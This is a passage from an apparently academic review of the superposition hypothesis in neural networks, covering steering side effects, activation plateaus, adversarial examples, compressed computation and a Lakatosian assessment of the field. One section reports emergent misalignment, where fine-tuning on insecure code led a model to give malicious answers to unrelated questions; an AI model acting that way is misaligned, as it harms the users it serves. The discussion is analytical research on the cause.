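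This agrees with the prediction, but the reason may be different. Elhage and colleagues imagined a network that avoids superposition because it has more neurons. Chaudhari and colleagues kept the total number of dimensions the same, and their networks with experts had less superposition mainly because they stored fewer features. Those networks also had higher reconstruction errors than the ordinary network, although the gap narrowed with more experts. The router had an unrealistic advantage too, because it received all 100 features before compression. In a language model, the router reads the same crowded activation vector as everything else.

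Rival explanations also predict less mixing in these models. If features share neurons by accident, spreading them over more neurons makes collisions rarer. If the router sorts inputs by topic, each expert's neurons receive fewer kinds of text and respond to fewer unrelated things, whether or not features outnumber dimensions. In a related experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Kong and colleagues split neurons into several sparser ones without adding non-zero weights. This reduced polysemanticity and improved accuracy, and splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well. The experiment fits the idea that crowding causes collisions between features, but it did not involve experts or a router. A closer test of the 2022 prediction would compare trained language models of both kinds that use equal amounts of compute, and measure overlap between features that researchers had named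 beforehand.

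## Interference as a prediction about interventions and attacks

Experimenters can also change a network's activations or inputs and see what else changes. If features share dimensions, altering one should disturb others by amounts that can be predicted from how much they overlap. A network without superposition should not show these disturbances, unless something else causes them.

### Side effects of steering and ablation

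Steering with s times direction wᵢ changes the readout of feature j by s(wᵢ·wⱼ), through the same overlap that causes ordinary crosstalk. Ablation deletes a feature. The simplest version subtracts whatever part of the activation vector lies along the feature's direction:

h′ = h − (wᵢ·h)wᵢ

When only feature j is active, deleting feature i still lowers the readout of feature j by a fraction (wᵢ·wⱼ)². In the pentagon, deleting feature 3 while only feature 1 is active cuts the readout of feature 1 from 1 to 0.35. The drop is far smaller in wide layers, as the table shows for random feature directions of length 1.

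| Layer width | Typical shift in another readout from a push of strength 1 | Typical share of another active feature lost to ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.063 | 0.4% |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.1% |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.02% |

Later layers have to filter out ordinary crosstalk between features, so they should also filter out weak pushes along a feature's direction. Among 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a given direction's largest overlap with any other is about 0.07. If nothing else is active, a push along that direction must reach about seven times normal strength before any other feature reads 0.5. Side effects should therefore appear abruptly as the push gets stronger, and overlaps measured beforehand should predict which features are affected first.

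Published steering results rarely allow this comparison. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) steered the language model Gemma 2 9B as it continued the words "The other day I met someone who". Steering towards poverty produced text about a man with no money for food, and steering towards both poverty and femininity produced text about a homeless woman. Homelessness is a side effect of sorts, but the meaning of poverty can explain it without any accidental overlap. The editing score from the Paris-to-Japan test penalises unwanted changes, but doesn't relate them to the overlap between latents.

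Errors in the estimated direction also cause side effects. Suppose that a layer has 4,096 dimensions and perpendicular features, and that a researcher's estimate of one feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the true one. If the estimate has unit length, the part of it perpendicular to the true direction has length 0.6 and typically overlaps with each of the other features by 0.6/√4,096, or about 0.009. That is more than half the effect expected from superposition, and it shrinks with width in the same way. Small side effects that fade in wider layers are therefore not enough to show superposition.

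We learn even less about the number of features from a successful intervention, because steering also works along perpendicular features and along mixtures of them. Shi and colleagues rank evidence about a feature, from showing that it is present to explaining the network's computation, and require interventions for the higher ranks. But their scale applies to one feature at a time, whereas superposition is a claim about how many features there are.

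### Activation plateaus

The prediction that networks filter out small disturbances has received more attention. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) reasoned that a network computing with superposed features needs some form of error correction to keep interference from growing out of control. Small changes to its activations should then barely affect its output. Researchers have found such regions of low sensitivity around the activations that language models produce on real text, and call them activation plateaus.

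In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually changed the activation vector just after the first layer from its value for one prompt to its value for another. The output typically changed quickly at one boundary and stayed almost constant before and after it. Hundreds or thousands of the network's internal gates changed sign along the way, so these plateaus are not just the small regions within which a ReLU-like network is linear. Networks with random weights had no plateaus, and the boundaries became sharper with training and in larger models.

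The random networks show that training creates the plateaus, but not that superposition is the reason. Prompts with different meanings fell in different regions, and any model that has learned to treat similar inputs alike should have such regions. A network with a separate neuron for every feature could have them too.

If a network filters interference out of each feature separately, any realistic sparse sum of its features should sit on a plateau. But *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found weaker plateaus around activation vectors assembled from sparse autoencoder latents than around real activations. Either the latents are poor estimates of the features, which is quite possible, or the filtering depends on the whole combination of features.

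### Are feature directions special?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim devised a more specific test. Error correction should suppress crosstalk but let real features through, so a network should respond more to a push along one feature direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of two. They rotated activation vectors in an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping their length fixed, and recorded how far they had to go before the activations near the output changed by a set amount. They then fitted an exponent p to the results for each pair of directions:

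(x/x₁)^p + (y/y₁)^p = 1

Here x and y are the parts of a mixed push along the two directions when it leaves the plateau, and x₁ and y₁ are the pushes needed along each direction alone. If p is 2, mixtures are as effective as pure directions once both are put on the same scale. A larger p means that mixtures have to go further, and an infinite p would mean that each direction has an independent threshold. These are the averages for Gemma 2 9B:

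| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Atoms of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Directions found by searching for a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
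| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The random pairs are a good control because their directions have the overall statistics of real activations but no shared concept. The result for matched texts also held in five other language models, and p fell smoothly towards 2 as the researchers rotated the matched-text directions towards random ones.

However, the effect is small. The median exponent p for matched texts was 2.3, so an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone. If the directions had independent thresholds, the push would have to be 41% larger. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The effect in language models could therefore be larger than measured if the feature directions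 were poorly estimated.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that p must exceed 2 in a network with superposition. When p is 2, the response depends on at most m independent sensitivities, too few to favour all the directions of a larger set of features over their mixtures. But a p above 2 doesn't establish superposition, because a network with perpendicular features and a separate threshold for each would also have one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested 33 directions based on matched texts, far fewer than the model has dimensions. They also acknowledge that later layers might return unusual activations to the normal range without treating features individually. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high exponent found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

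The test would bear on superposition if researchers looked for more than m separate peaks in sensitivity in a layer of m dimensions. If features are perpendicular and each has its own threshold, sensitivity peaks along at most m axes. Such features would be hard to reconcile with 769 distinct peaks in a layer of 768 dimensions.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Filters only have to handle the crosstalk that normally occurs, but an attacker chooses the worst possible combination of small changes. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that in a toy network without superposition, the weights from the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, …). With superposition they are more like (1, ε, −ε, …), so an attacker can slightly change many other features in ways whose effects on that output add up.

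The geometry of overlapping directions determines how much this helps. In the best arrangement of n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squares of these weights add up to n/m on average. An attack of fixed length can therefore move a linear readout up to about √(n/m) times as far as it could without overlap, and cause n/m times the squared error. The toy model fits this prediction well. Elhage and colleagues allowed attacks of up to 10% of the average input's length and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to say how much of this applies to real networks.

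Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment on networks that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, using attacks that follow the gradient of the error. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. They also trained networks on attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones, a method called adversarial training. This reduced superposition, but many of the resulting networks were more robust than their features per dimension would suggest. Vulnerability must therefore depend on the pattern of overlaps as well as the number of features.

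### A formula for the best attack

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out that pattern for a simple classifier. Each input contains evidence for k classes, and the network must name the class with the most. A matrix E compresses the input into m dimensions, and the score for class c is the dot product of the result with a direction w_c. To raise the score of class b relative to class a, the best change to the input, for a given length, is proportional to

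Eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

The network writes and reads evidence for a class along nearly the same direction, so an attack from class a to class b changes the evidence for class c in proportion to w_c·(w_b − w_a), where w_c is the direction for class c. Suppose classes 1 and 2 have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attack is from 1 to 2. If class 3 has direction (0.71, 0.71), the attack doesn't change its evidence. If class 3 has direction (0.71, −0.71), its evidence falls by 1.41 for every unit of change in the other two. Some researchers attribute adversarial vulnerability to low-rank weights, which use few independent dimensions. Both arrangements have the same rank, so rank alone can't predict how the attack affects class 3.

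Stevinson and colleagues compared the attacks predicted by the formula with those found by a standard search. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement hardly tests superposition, because the formula's proof requires only that the network is linear and holds whether or not directions overlap. The search follows the gradient, which in a linear network is a combination of the same vectors the formula uses, so the agreement confirms that the search works.

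Attacks designed for one network often fool another, and the formula could explain why. The formula depends only on dot products, so two networks with the same pattern of overlaps have the same best attacks. When the input features were uncorrelated, networks trained from different seeds arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate was 33% when features were correlated in pairs, and 98% when the correlations formed a cycle that fixed the whole arrangement.

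With as many dimensions as classes, the network represented the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attack counted only if it left the true answer unchanged, and a linear network with that much room can compute the evidence for each class exactly. The result shows that overlap was the source of vulnerability in this task, which had few other possible sources. A separate experiment varied the crowding, and measured the share of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack:

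| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Within each row, adding classes increases both crowding and the difficulty of the task, so their effects can't be separated. Comparing the two rows avoids this problem. Accuracy under attack was 11.1% for the network with eight classes in two dimensions but 87.2% for the one with ten classes in five dimensions. The second network was far more robust even though it had more classes to tell apart, as the prediction about width implies.

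### Attacks on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also inserted a narrow layer just before the output of image classifiers. An attack that made a classifier label a truck as a car also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses. With ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on classes not involved in the attack was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

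Much of this pattern follows from the design. The class scores are linear in the narrow layer's activations, and in two dimensions any successful attack has to move the activation vector roughly from one class towards the other. That movement largely determines how the remaining classes' scores change. Classes may also overlap because they look alike, as cats and dogs do, rather than because the layer has too few dimensions. Strong weight decay produced a similar effect in a classifier with 384 dimensions and only ten classes. Its activations used few of those dimensions, so directions can crowd together even when the layer has enough dimensions to separate them.

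Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet18, another image classifier, in which they could not control superposition directly. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of it with different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpreted this as a sign of less superposition. They had no other hypothesis for the result. In the spirit of Popper, they argued that their hypothesis deserves credit for predicting something surprising, even if someone later finds another explanation.

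Alternatively, adversarial training may teach a network to discard fine detail, leaving activations that any compression method can reconstruct more easily. If so, the errors of principal component analysis would fall too, which could be checked. Gorton and Lewis also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active latents in the last stage from 126 to 351. But the autoencoder was trained on ordinary images and might need more latents for any unusual activation vector. A suitable control would disturb the activations by the same amount without fooling the classifier.

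### A feature count that rises when it should fall

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a new measure. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

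F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, and a value above 1 indicates that features have to share neurons. On toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights. It can also indicate that there is no superposition. When the researchers compressed networks that reverse or sort sequences, F did not exceed the number of dimensions, and performance collapsed instead. This fits the theory, because these tasks probably lack the sparsity that superposition needs.

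Adversarial training raised F to as much as double its original value in networks that distinguished two classes of images, and lowered it by up to 60% in networks that distinguished ten. Wider networks tended to gain effective features and narrower ones to lose them. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features to networks with spare capacity and removes features from those without it.

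The results refute the prediction that adversarial training always lowers this count, but not the superposition hypothesis, which implies nothing about adversarial training. Superposition and vulnerability could also still be linked, because a network might add features while rearranging them so that attackers can exploit their overlaps less. Gorton and Lewis's experiments with toy networks already suggested that the arrangement matters. F can also rise without superposition. If it rises from 50 to 100 in a layer of 512 neurons, each feature can still have its own neuron. The main comparisons give F relative to its value before adversarial training, which doesn't show whether it rose above the number of neurons.

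The measure may also be at fault, because F describes how evenly activity is spread over latents and doesn't measure how much they overlap. In the example of coloured shapes, nine equally common latents for the combinations would give F = 9 in a layer of six dimensions. This would indicate superposition even though the colours and shapes are at right angles. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F for comparisons rather than as an absolute count, but even comparisons could mislead if adversarial training changes how an autoencoder divides up the activations.

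Both groups studied ResNet-18 but got apparently opposite results. Gorton and Lewis inferred less superposition after adversarial training, while Bereska and colleagues found up to four times as many effective features in the later layers. Their proxies for superposition may measure different things. The revised theory could also explain the difference, since Gorton and Lewis's networks had learned ImageNet, a much harder task than the ten-class one that Bereska and colleagues used.

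That makes the revision testable. Someone could apply both measures to the same networks and predict from the width and the number of classes where F will start to fall. Without a prediction made in advance, the theory could explain either a rise or a fall, because "capacity" and "complexity" are so loosely defined. The theory also has trouble explaining why, within a single ResNet-18, early layers lost effective features while later ones gained them, and why some networks gained features under mild adversarial training but lost them under stronger training. I would say the original prediction failed and its replacement is promising but largely untested.

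### Harmful side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task, changes the model more permanently than steering does. Researchers found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Minegishi and colleagues proposed in 2026 that superposition contributes to this effect. They reason that, as with steering, strengthening one feature also strengthens others in proportion to their overlap with it, including harmful ones.

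A network might place the directions for insecure code and malice close together because both involve doing harm, even if it had room to separate them, so their closeness alone would not be enough to show interference. A good control would compare pairs of features that are equally related in meaning but overlap by different amounts. Another would include harmless features that overlap with the trained feature as much as malice does, since they should grow as much as malice if interference is the cause.

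Rival explanations of the behaviour don't require features to overlap by accident. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to features that represent a kind of character. If training on bad code strengthens a malicious persona, the model would act maliciously in other contexts too, because producing malice is that feature's normal function. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone if training penalises changes elsewhere. The general solution is better by the standards of ordinary training, with a lower loss and more resistance to disturbance. This counts against the idea that overlap makes the spread unavoidable, though the penalty might work by finding a direction that cancels the side effects.

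### Which results a rival could also explain

The existence of adversarial examples is weak evidence for superposition, because high-dimensional inputs can produce them even when no features share directions. Suppose a classifier adds up the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, each with a weight of 1 or −1. Raising or lowering each number by 0.01 to match the sign of its weight shifts the total by about 31, while choosing up or down at random typically shifts it by about 0.6. Attacks can also transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns. These explanations account for why attacks exist and transfer between real classifiers, but they give little basis for predicting which uninvolved classes an attack will disturb.

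Most of the results for real networks have a rival explanation of this kind. Learned robustness could produce plateaus, perpendicular features with thresholds could produce exponents above 2, and simpler activations could explain why robust classifiers are easier to reconstruct. The toy classifiers provide better evidence because their vulnerability depends on how much room the features have and how their known directions are arranged. To get similar evidence from a language model, researchers would have to choose unrelated features in advance, measure their overlaps on ordinary text, and predict which ones a push will disturb and how strongly. They could then repeat the test on wider models trained on the same data.

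## Computing more functions than there are neurons

A network has to compute new features as well as store old ones. To recognise "social security", for example, it needs a value that is high only when "social" comes directly before "security". Researchers call it "computation in superposition" when a layer computes more such functions than it has neurons. The claim that a layer does this is stronger than the claim that it stores features in superposition, because a layer can store features A and B without computing "A and B".

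In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained an early example, a network that had to output the absolute value of each of its sparse inputs. One absolute value normally takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The trained network had fewer neurons than inputs, so inputs shared neurons. When sharing added a false positive signal to an output, another neuron could push that output below zero, and a final ReLU set it to zero. The researchers chose absolute value because reproducing the inputs did not require a ReLU in the middle layer. In a network trained to reproduce them, the biases had grown until the neurons behaved linearly.

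### All pairwise ANDs on shared neurons

A single neuron can compute the AND of two on/off features as ReLU(A + B − 1), the same step that picked out red circles among the coloured shapes. But giving every pair among a thousand features its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues proved that far fewer are enough if only a few features are on at once. Their construction has three parts:

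1. Each neuron reads a small random share of the features, all with a weight of 1.
2. A constant of −1 keeps the neuron at zero unless at least two of its features are on.
3. The readout for "A and B" averages all the neurons that read both A and B.

Suppose that 20,000 neurons each read 5% of the 1,000 features, so that about 50 neurons read both A and B. When only A and B are on, all 50 output 1, so their average is 1. When only A and C are on, only the 5% or so of the 50 that also read C output 1, so the average is about 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 distinguishes the two cases. But when A is on with ten other features and B is off, the average rises to about 0.5 and the method fails.

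For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. If the features reach the layer already in superposition, the required number of neurons grows roughly as the square root of the number of features. The formal guarantee holds only for layers much wider than in this example.

Repeated computation is harder because errors build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with layers that reduce the errors. They also show that features must be recoverable to a stricter standard for computation than for storage. Even if a threshold separates "on" from "off" for both A and B, the margin can be too small for any single further layer to make "A and B" readable.

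The weights in this construction are chosen by hand, so it proves that computation in superposition is possible, but not that training produces it. Reading the ANDs out of a trained network would not show that training produces it either, because they can be read out of random networks too. Hänni and colleagues add that real features may be neither on/off nor sparse, and that their whole way of looking at the problem could turn out to be "thoroughly confused".

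### What the limits forbid

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first limits on how much a layer can compute this way. The basic argument is by counting. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights, each stored in 8 bits. The table holds 8 million bits, so there are at most 2^8,000,000 ways to set the weights. Suppose also that the layer must output the ANDs of 460,000 chosen pairs of features in a particular order. There are about 2^8,000,000 possible orders, and each needs its own setting of the weights. If the list of pairs were much longer, there would be too few settings to cover every order.

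A layer of n neurons that can be set up for any such task can compute at most about n²/log n functions, ignoring constant factors, but it could store a number of features that grows exponentially with n. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the limit on computation when at most two features are active at once, although its size grows exponentially with the number of active features.

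The limit rules out a design that could learn any list of exponentially many functions, as well as compressing a network's weights beyond a certain point while keeping that flexibility. But Shi and colleagues point out that it does not constrain a single specialised network. Hänni and colleagues' network can compute about m²/2 ANDs, far more than n², with roughly √m neurons because its task is always the same, so its weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute.

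A trained layer that computed more than n²/log n functions would therefore not contradict the theorem. A layer below that limit may or may not use superposition, since a layer that computes one function per neuron is also below it. Researchers have to examine trained networks to find out whether training produces computation in superposition.

### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) tested a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms on a network meant to compute more functions than it had neurons. Its input was a list of 100 features, most of them zero and the rest between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix turned this list into a vector in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. Fifty ReLU neurons took this vector as input and added their output to it, and the transpose of the same matrix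 turned the sum back into 100 numbers. The correct output for each feature x was x + ReLU(x). The residual stream already carried x, so the neurons seemed to have only the 100 ReLUs left to compute.

Without superposition, the obvious solution is to compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the others. When an ignored feature is active, its squared error is zero if x is negative and averages 1/3 if x is positive, or 1/6 overall. Averaged over all 100 features, this gives a baseline loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

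The trained network beat the baseline, so Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. With their method, they found a component of the weights for each of the 100 functions. They were less sure that this was superposition, because they suspected that the solution depended too little on sparsity. They called it "compressed computation" to distinguish it from superposition.

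Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low loss to the residual stream. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, and the neurons had to cancel the resulting crosstalk. For feature i, they actually had to produce

ReLU(xᵢ) + (sum over all other features j of Mᵢⱼxⱼ)

where Mᵢⱼ is the overlap between features i and j with its sign reversed. Bhagat and colleagues replaced the original network with an equivalent one that had no residual stream and had this formula as its target. They could then change M while leaving everything else alone.

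The network no longer beat the baseline when M was set to zero. It should still have done so if it had been computing 100 ReLUs in superposition. With random numbers in M, the network beat the baseline again. Its advantage grew as the typical size of those numbers increased to about 0.03, then shrank as they got larger.

Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the mixing had only helped training find a superposed solution that would then work without it. They took a network trained with mixing and continued its training on clean targets. Its loss went straight back to the baseline.

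An extra term in the target can lower the loss, likely because 50 neurons can handle only about 50 independent directions of the target. Without mixing, leaving out any direction raises the loss by the same amount. Mixing makes some directions matter less than others, and the network can leave out the ones that matter least. This fits the finding that the neurons' weights lay mostly along the 50 directions that the mixing had strengthened.

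Braun and colleagues had chosen a width of 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the baseline there, and they attributed its worse results in narrower streams to interference. But that width also gives overlaps of about 0.03, close to the amount of mixing that helps most. By choosing the width according to the result, they may have selected a set-up in which the artefact was especially large.

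Bhagat and colleagues reasonably include "probably" in their title. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs without error bars. The baseline of 0.083 is exact only for clean targets, and a network that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M alone beat that baseline but did not match the trained network. These caveats do not restore support for the original reading, because the test with M set to zero uses clean targets, where the baseline is exact.

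### The same task with a different loss

Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote both papers, returned to the problem with Ferreira da Silva in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026). They removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x) for each of the 100 features. Each feature was active 2% of the time. Under ordinary squared error, the network again computed half the functions and ignored the rest, with ten random seeds.

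They then trained it on the fourth power of the error. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as two errors of 0.71. Under the fourth power it adds twice as much, so training favors spreading the error over all the features instead of concentrating it on half of them. The network computed all 100 functions about equally well. To measure the spread, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. This ratio was 0.999 under squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for every higher exponent they tried, from 2.5 to 8.

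They also worked out how the network did this. Each feature had large positive weights to its own set of five to seven neurons and small negative weights to the others, and each neuron belonged to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output weights mostly mapped each set of neurons back to its feature. To test this explanation, they placed the activations that one feature produced on the neurons belonging to another. In every pair they tested, the second feature then had the highest output.

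This transplant shows that the choice of neurons identifies the feature, regardless of exactly how strongly they activate. It does not show superposition by itself, because a network with one neuron per feature would also pass this test. The evidence for superposition is the code together with low errors on all 100 functions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also built networks from codes they designed, with five neurons per feature. These networks have only three adjustable numbers: a weight for neurons in a feature's set, a weight for the other neurons and a scale for the output. The table gives each network's fourth-power loss as a multiple of the trained network's.

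| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 56 |
| Half the functions exact, half ignored | 28 |
| The same, with a constant output for the ignored half | 26 |
| Random code | 1.90 |
| Code that uses every neuron equally | 1.67 |
| Random code with overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Code that uses every neuron equally, with overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| The trained network's own code, with three numbers | 1.13 |

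The four rows for designed codes are the best evidence here that interference matters. With the same number of neurons and features, reducing the overlap between the features' sets of neurons lowered the loss, as superposition predicts. The trained network also appeared to limit interference. Its outputs for active features were about 19% too low, which reduced false signals on the inactive ones.

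Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found the same difference between the two losses in a separate set of 400 small networks. They measured how many features can be active at once while a linear readout with a threshold is still guaranteed to detect every one. With squared error, the guarantee failed as soon as two features were active. With the fourth power of the error, the limit rose from about 4.5 features in networks with 50 neurons to 10.5 in networks with 400. They had recorded their prediction of 10.79 before training the widest networks.

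In the control, random, untrained codes reached limits of about 3.2 and 8.9 at the same two widths, so the advantage of training fell from 42% at the smaller width to 18% at the larger. Much of the capacity comes from the geometry of random directions.

*Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters* reports that another small network learned a similar code on a different task. The network had to indicate which of many possible inputs were active, whatever their strength. The post includes the caveat that a toy network doesn't directly show what larger models do.

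### What is missing in a language model

The claim about the first network could be proved wrong because the researchers had specified its 100 functions themselves. They could therefore calculate how well 50 neurons could do without superposition, and could write the suspected cause of the low loss as a separate term and delete it. The method for splitting weights did not reveal this problem. It found the 100 components that Braun and colleagues expected, even though the network probably wasn't computing in superposition.

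No one has a list of the functions that a language model computes. Without one, researchers can't calculate the lowest loss that a model of the same size could reach without superposition, so they have no baseline for judging a low loss. Other possible causes of a low loss are also harder to remove, because transformers have residual connections too, and deleting them would leave a very different model. Researchers can still change a model's activations and compare models of different widths, but they first have to choose which functions to look for.

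Squared error produced superposition in the toy model of storage but not in this model of computation, so evidence of superposition in storage doesn't establish that it also occurs in computation. Language models are trained to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token, and it is unclear whether this loss is more like squared error or its fourth-power version.

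One common argument seems not to need a list. To continue "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", a model has to combine "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport". Language models have learned many facts like this, plausibly more than they have neurons for combining the words, so they would have to compute in superposition.

*Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes a counterexample to this kind of counting, in which a network recognises the names of famous athletes. Each first name gets a score and the matching surname gets the opposite score, such as +1 for Babe and −1 for Ruth, or +2 for Peyton and −2 for Manning. A correct pair adds up to zero, while "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1. Two ReLU neurons, one for positive totals and one for negative totals, can therefore recognise any number of pairs without superposition.

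The post also describes a six-neuron network that does use superposition. Each of eight athletes activates three neurons, and each neuron responds to four athletes. When the researchers trained a six-neuron network on the task, it used a mixture of the two methods.

The two-neuron trick is too limited to explain what language models do. It works only if no first or last name appears in more than one pair, but Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps share a first name. Its output also indicates only whether a full name is famous, so a later layer couldn't use it to look up the person's sport. The argument from facts is therefore stronger for facts that need a separate answer for each person than for recognizing famous names. Even then, one would have to check that the answers can't be computed from a few shared variables, as the directions between a thousand cities could be computed from their coordinates.

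## How the research programme responded to observations that did not fit

Researchers who trained sparse autoencoders on real networks soon found things that the simplest version of the superposition hypothesis did not predict. Latents split into narrower ones as dictionaries grew, representations of the days of the week lay on a circle, and even huge dictionaries left part of the activations unexplained. Few researchers gave up the hypothesis. They usually changed another assumption instead, about what features are like or how well autoencoders find them. Such changes could be seen as learning from evidence or as making excuses, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell the two apart.

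### Lakatos's test

Lakatos thought that Popper's standard would condemn too much good science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of Copernicus, whose theory implied that the nearest stars should shift slightly against the others as the earth goes round the sun. Nobody saw such a shift for nearly three centuries, but astronomers kept the theory, and in 1838 they detected the shift with better telescopes.

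Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core of central claims, which its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they revise when a prediction fails. A programme is progressive if its revisions predict something new and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its revisions only explain failed predictions afterwards, or if their new predictions keep failing. A prediction counts as new only if people would not have expected it from rival theories or common knowledge. Edmond Halley, for instance, used Newton's mechanics to predict when and where a comet would return, and it came back on schedule, about 76 years after its previous appearance. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, whose followers had expected the first socialist revolution in an advanced industrial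 country and explained afterwards why it had happened in Russia.

The hard core of research on superposition could reasonably be stated as follows, though nobody has done so officially: layers hold more features than they have dimensions, along overlapping directions, and sparsity keeps the features' values recoverable. The protective belt then includes the assumptions that each feature has a single direction, that the network places these directions mainly to limit interference, and that a large enough sparse autoencoder will find them.

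Work on a network that learned to play Othello is a good example of defending a hypothesis against contrary evidence, although the hypothesis concerned linear representation rather than superposition. Linear probes for black and white pieces had done badly, even though editing the network's activations suggested that it used the state of the board. Before anyone had checked, Chris Olah argued that the network might represent a different set of features linearly. Neel Nanda independently had the same idea and found the features, which distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Moving the activations along these features' directions also changed which moves the network made. Anyone could test the new explanation with an ordinary probe, so it could easily have failed.

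### Latents that split

Early experiments on artificial data suggested that researchers might be able to count a network's features by comparing autoencoders of different sizes. Once an autoencoder had enough latents to represent every feature, larger ones should find the same features and leave their extra latents unused.

When Bricken and colleagues studied a language model using an autoencoder with 4,096 latents instead of 512, they found three latents for base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits) where there had been one. One responded mainly to the letters, one to the digits, and one to base64 that encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It continues in much larger dictionaries, and Leask and colleagues found that the latents in these dictionaries are often mixtures of more general ones. Shi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can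 do well on the usual tests while splitting one of the network's features into several latents.

Researchers usually amend the hypothesis to say that features come in families, and that the size of a dictionary determines how finely it divides each family. Features in the same family should then have similar directions, so that one atom in a small dictionary can represent them all. They generally do, but the same would be true if autoencoders were only sorting activation vectors into clusters, since similar inputs have similar vectors and more clusters always mean finer divisions. The finding therefore does little to distinguish superposition from rival explanations.

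The amendment also creates a problem for the claim that a layer has more features than dimensions. If the number of features depends on how finely someone chooses to divide them, the layer has no definite number of features to compare with its number of dimensions. A defender could set the level of detail according to which distinctions the network's later layers use, but would then have to find those distinctions without relying on the size of a dictionary.

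### Latents that fall silent

A latent that usually responds to words beginning with S may not activate on "short" because the dictionary has a more specific latent for that word. David Chanin and colleagues described this problem in 2024 and named it feature absorption. It makes a latent's description misleading, because the latent seems to track a general property but has exceptions that its top examples don't reveal.

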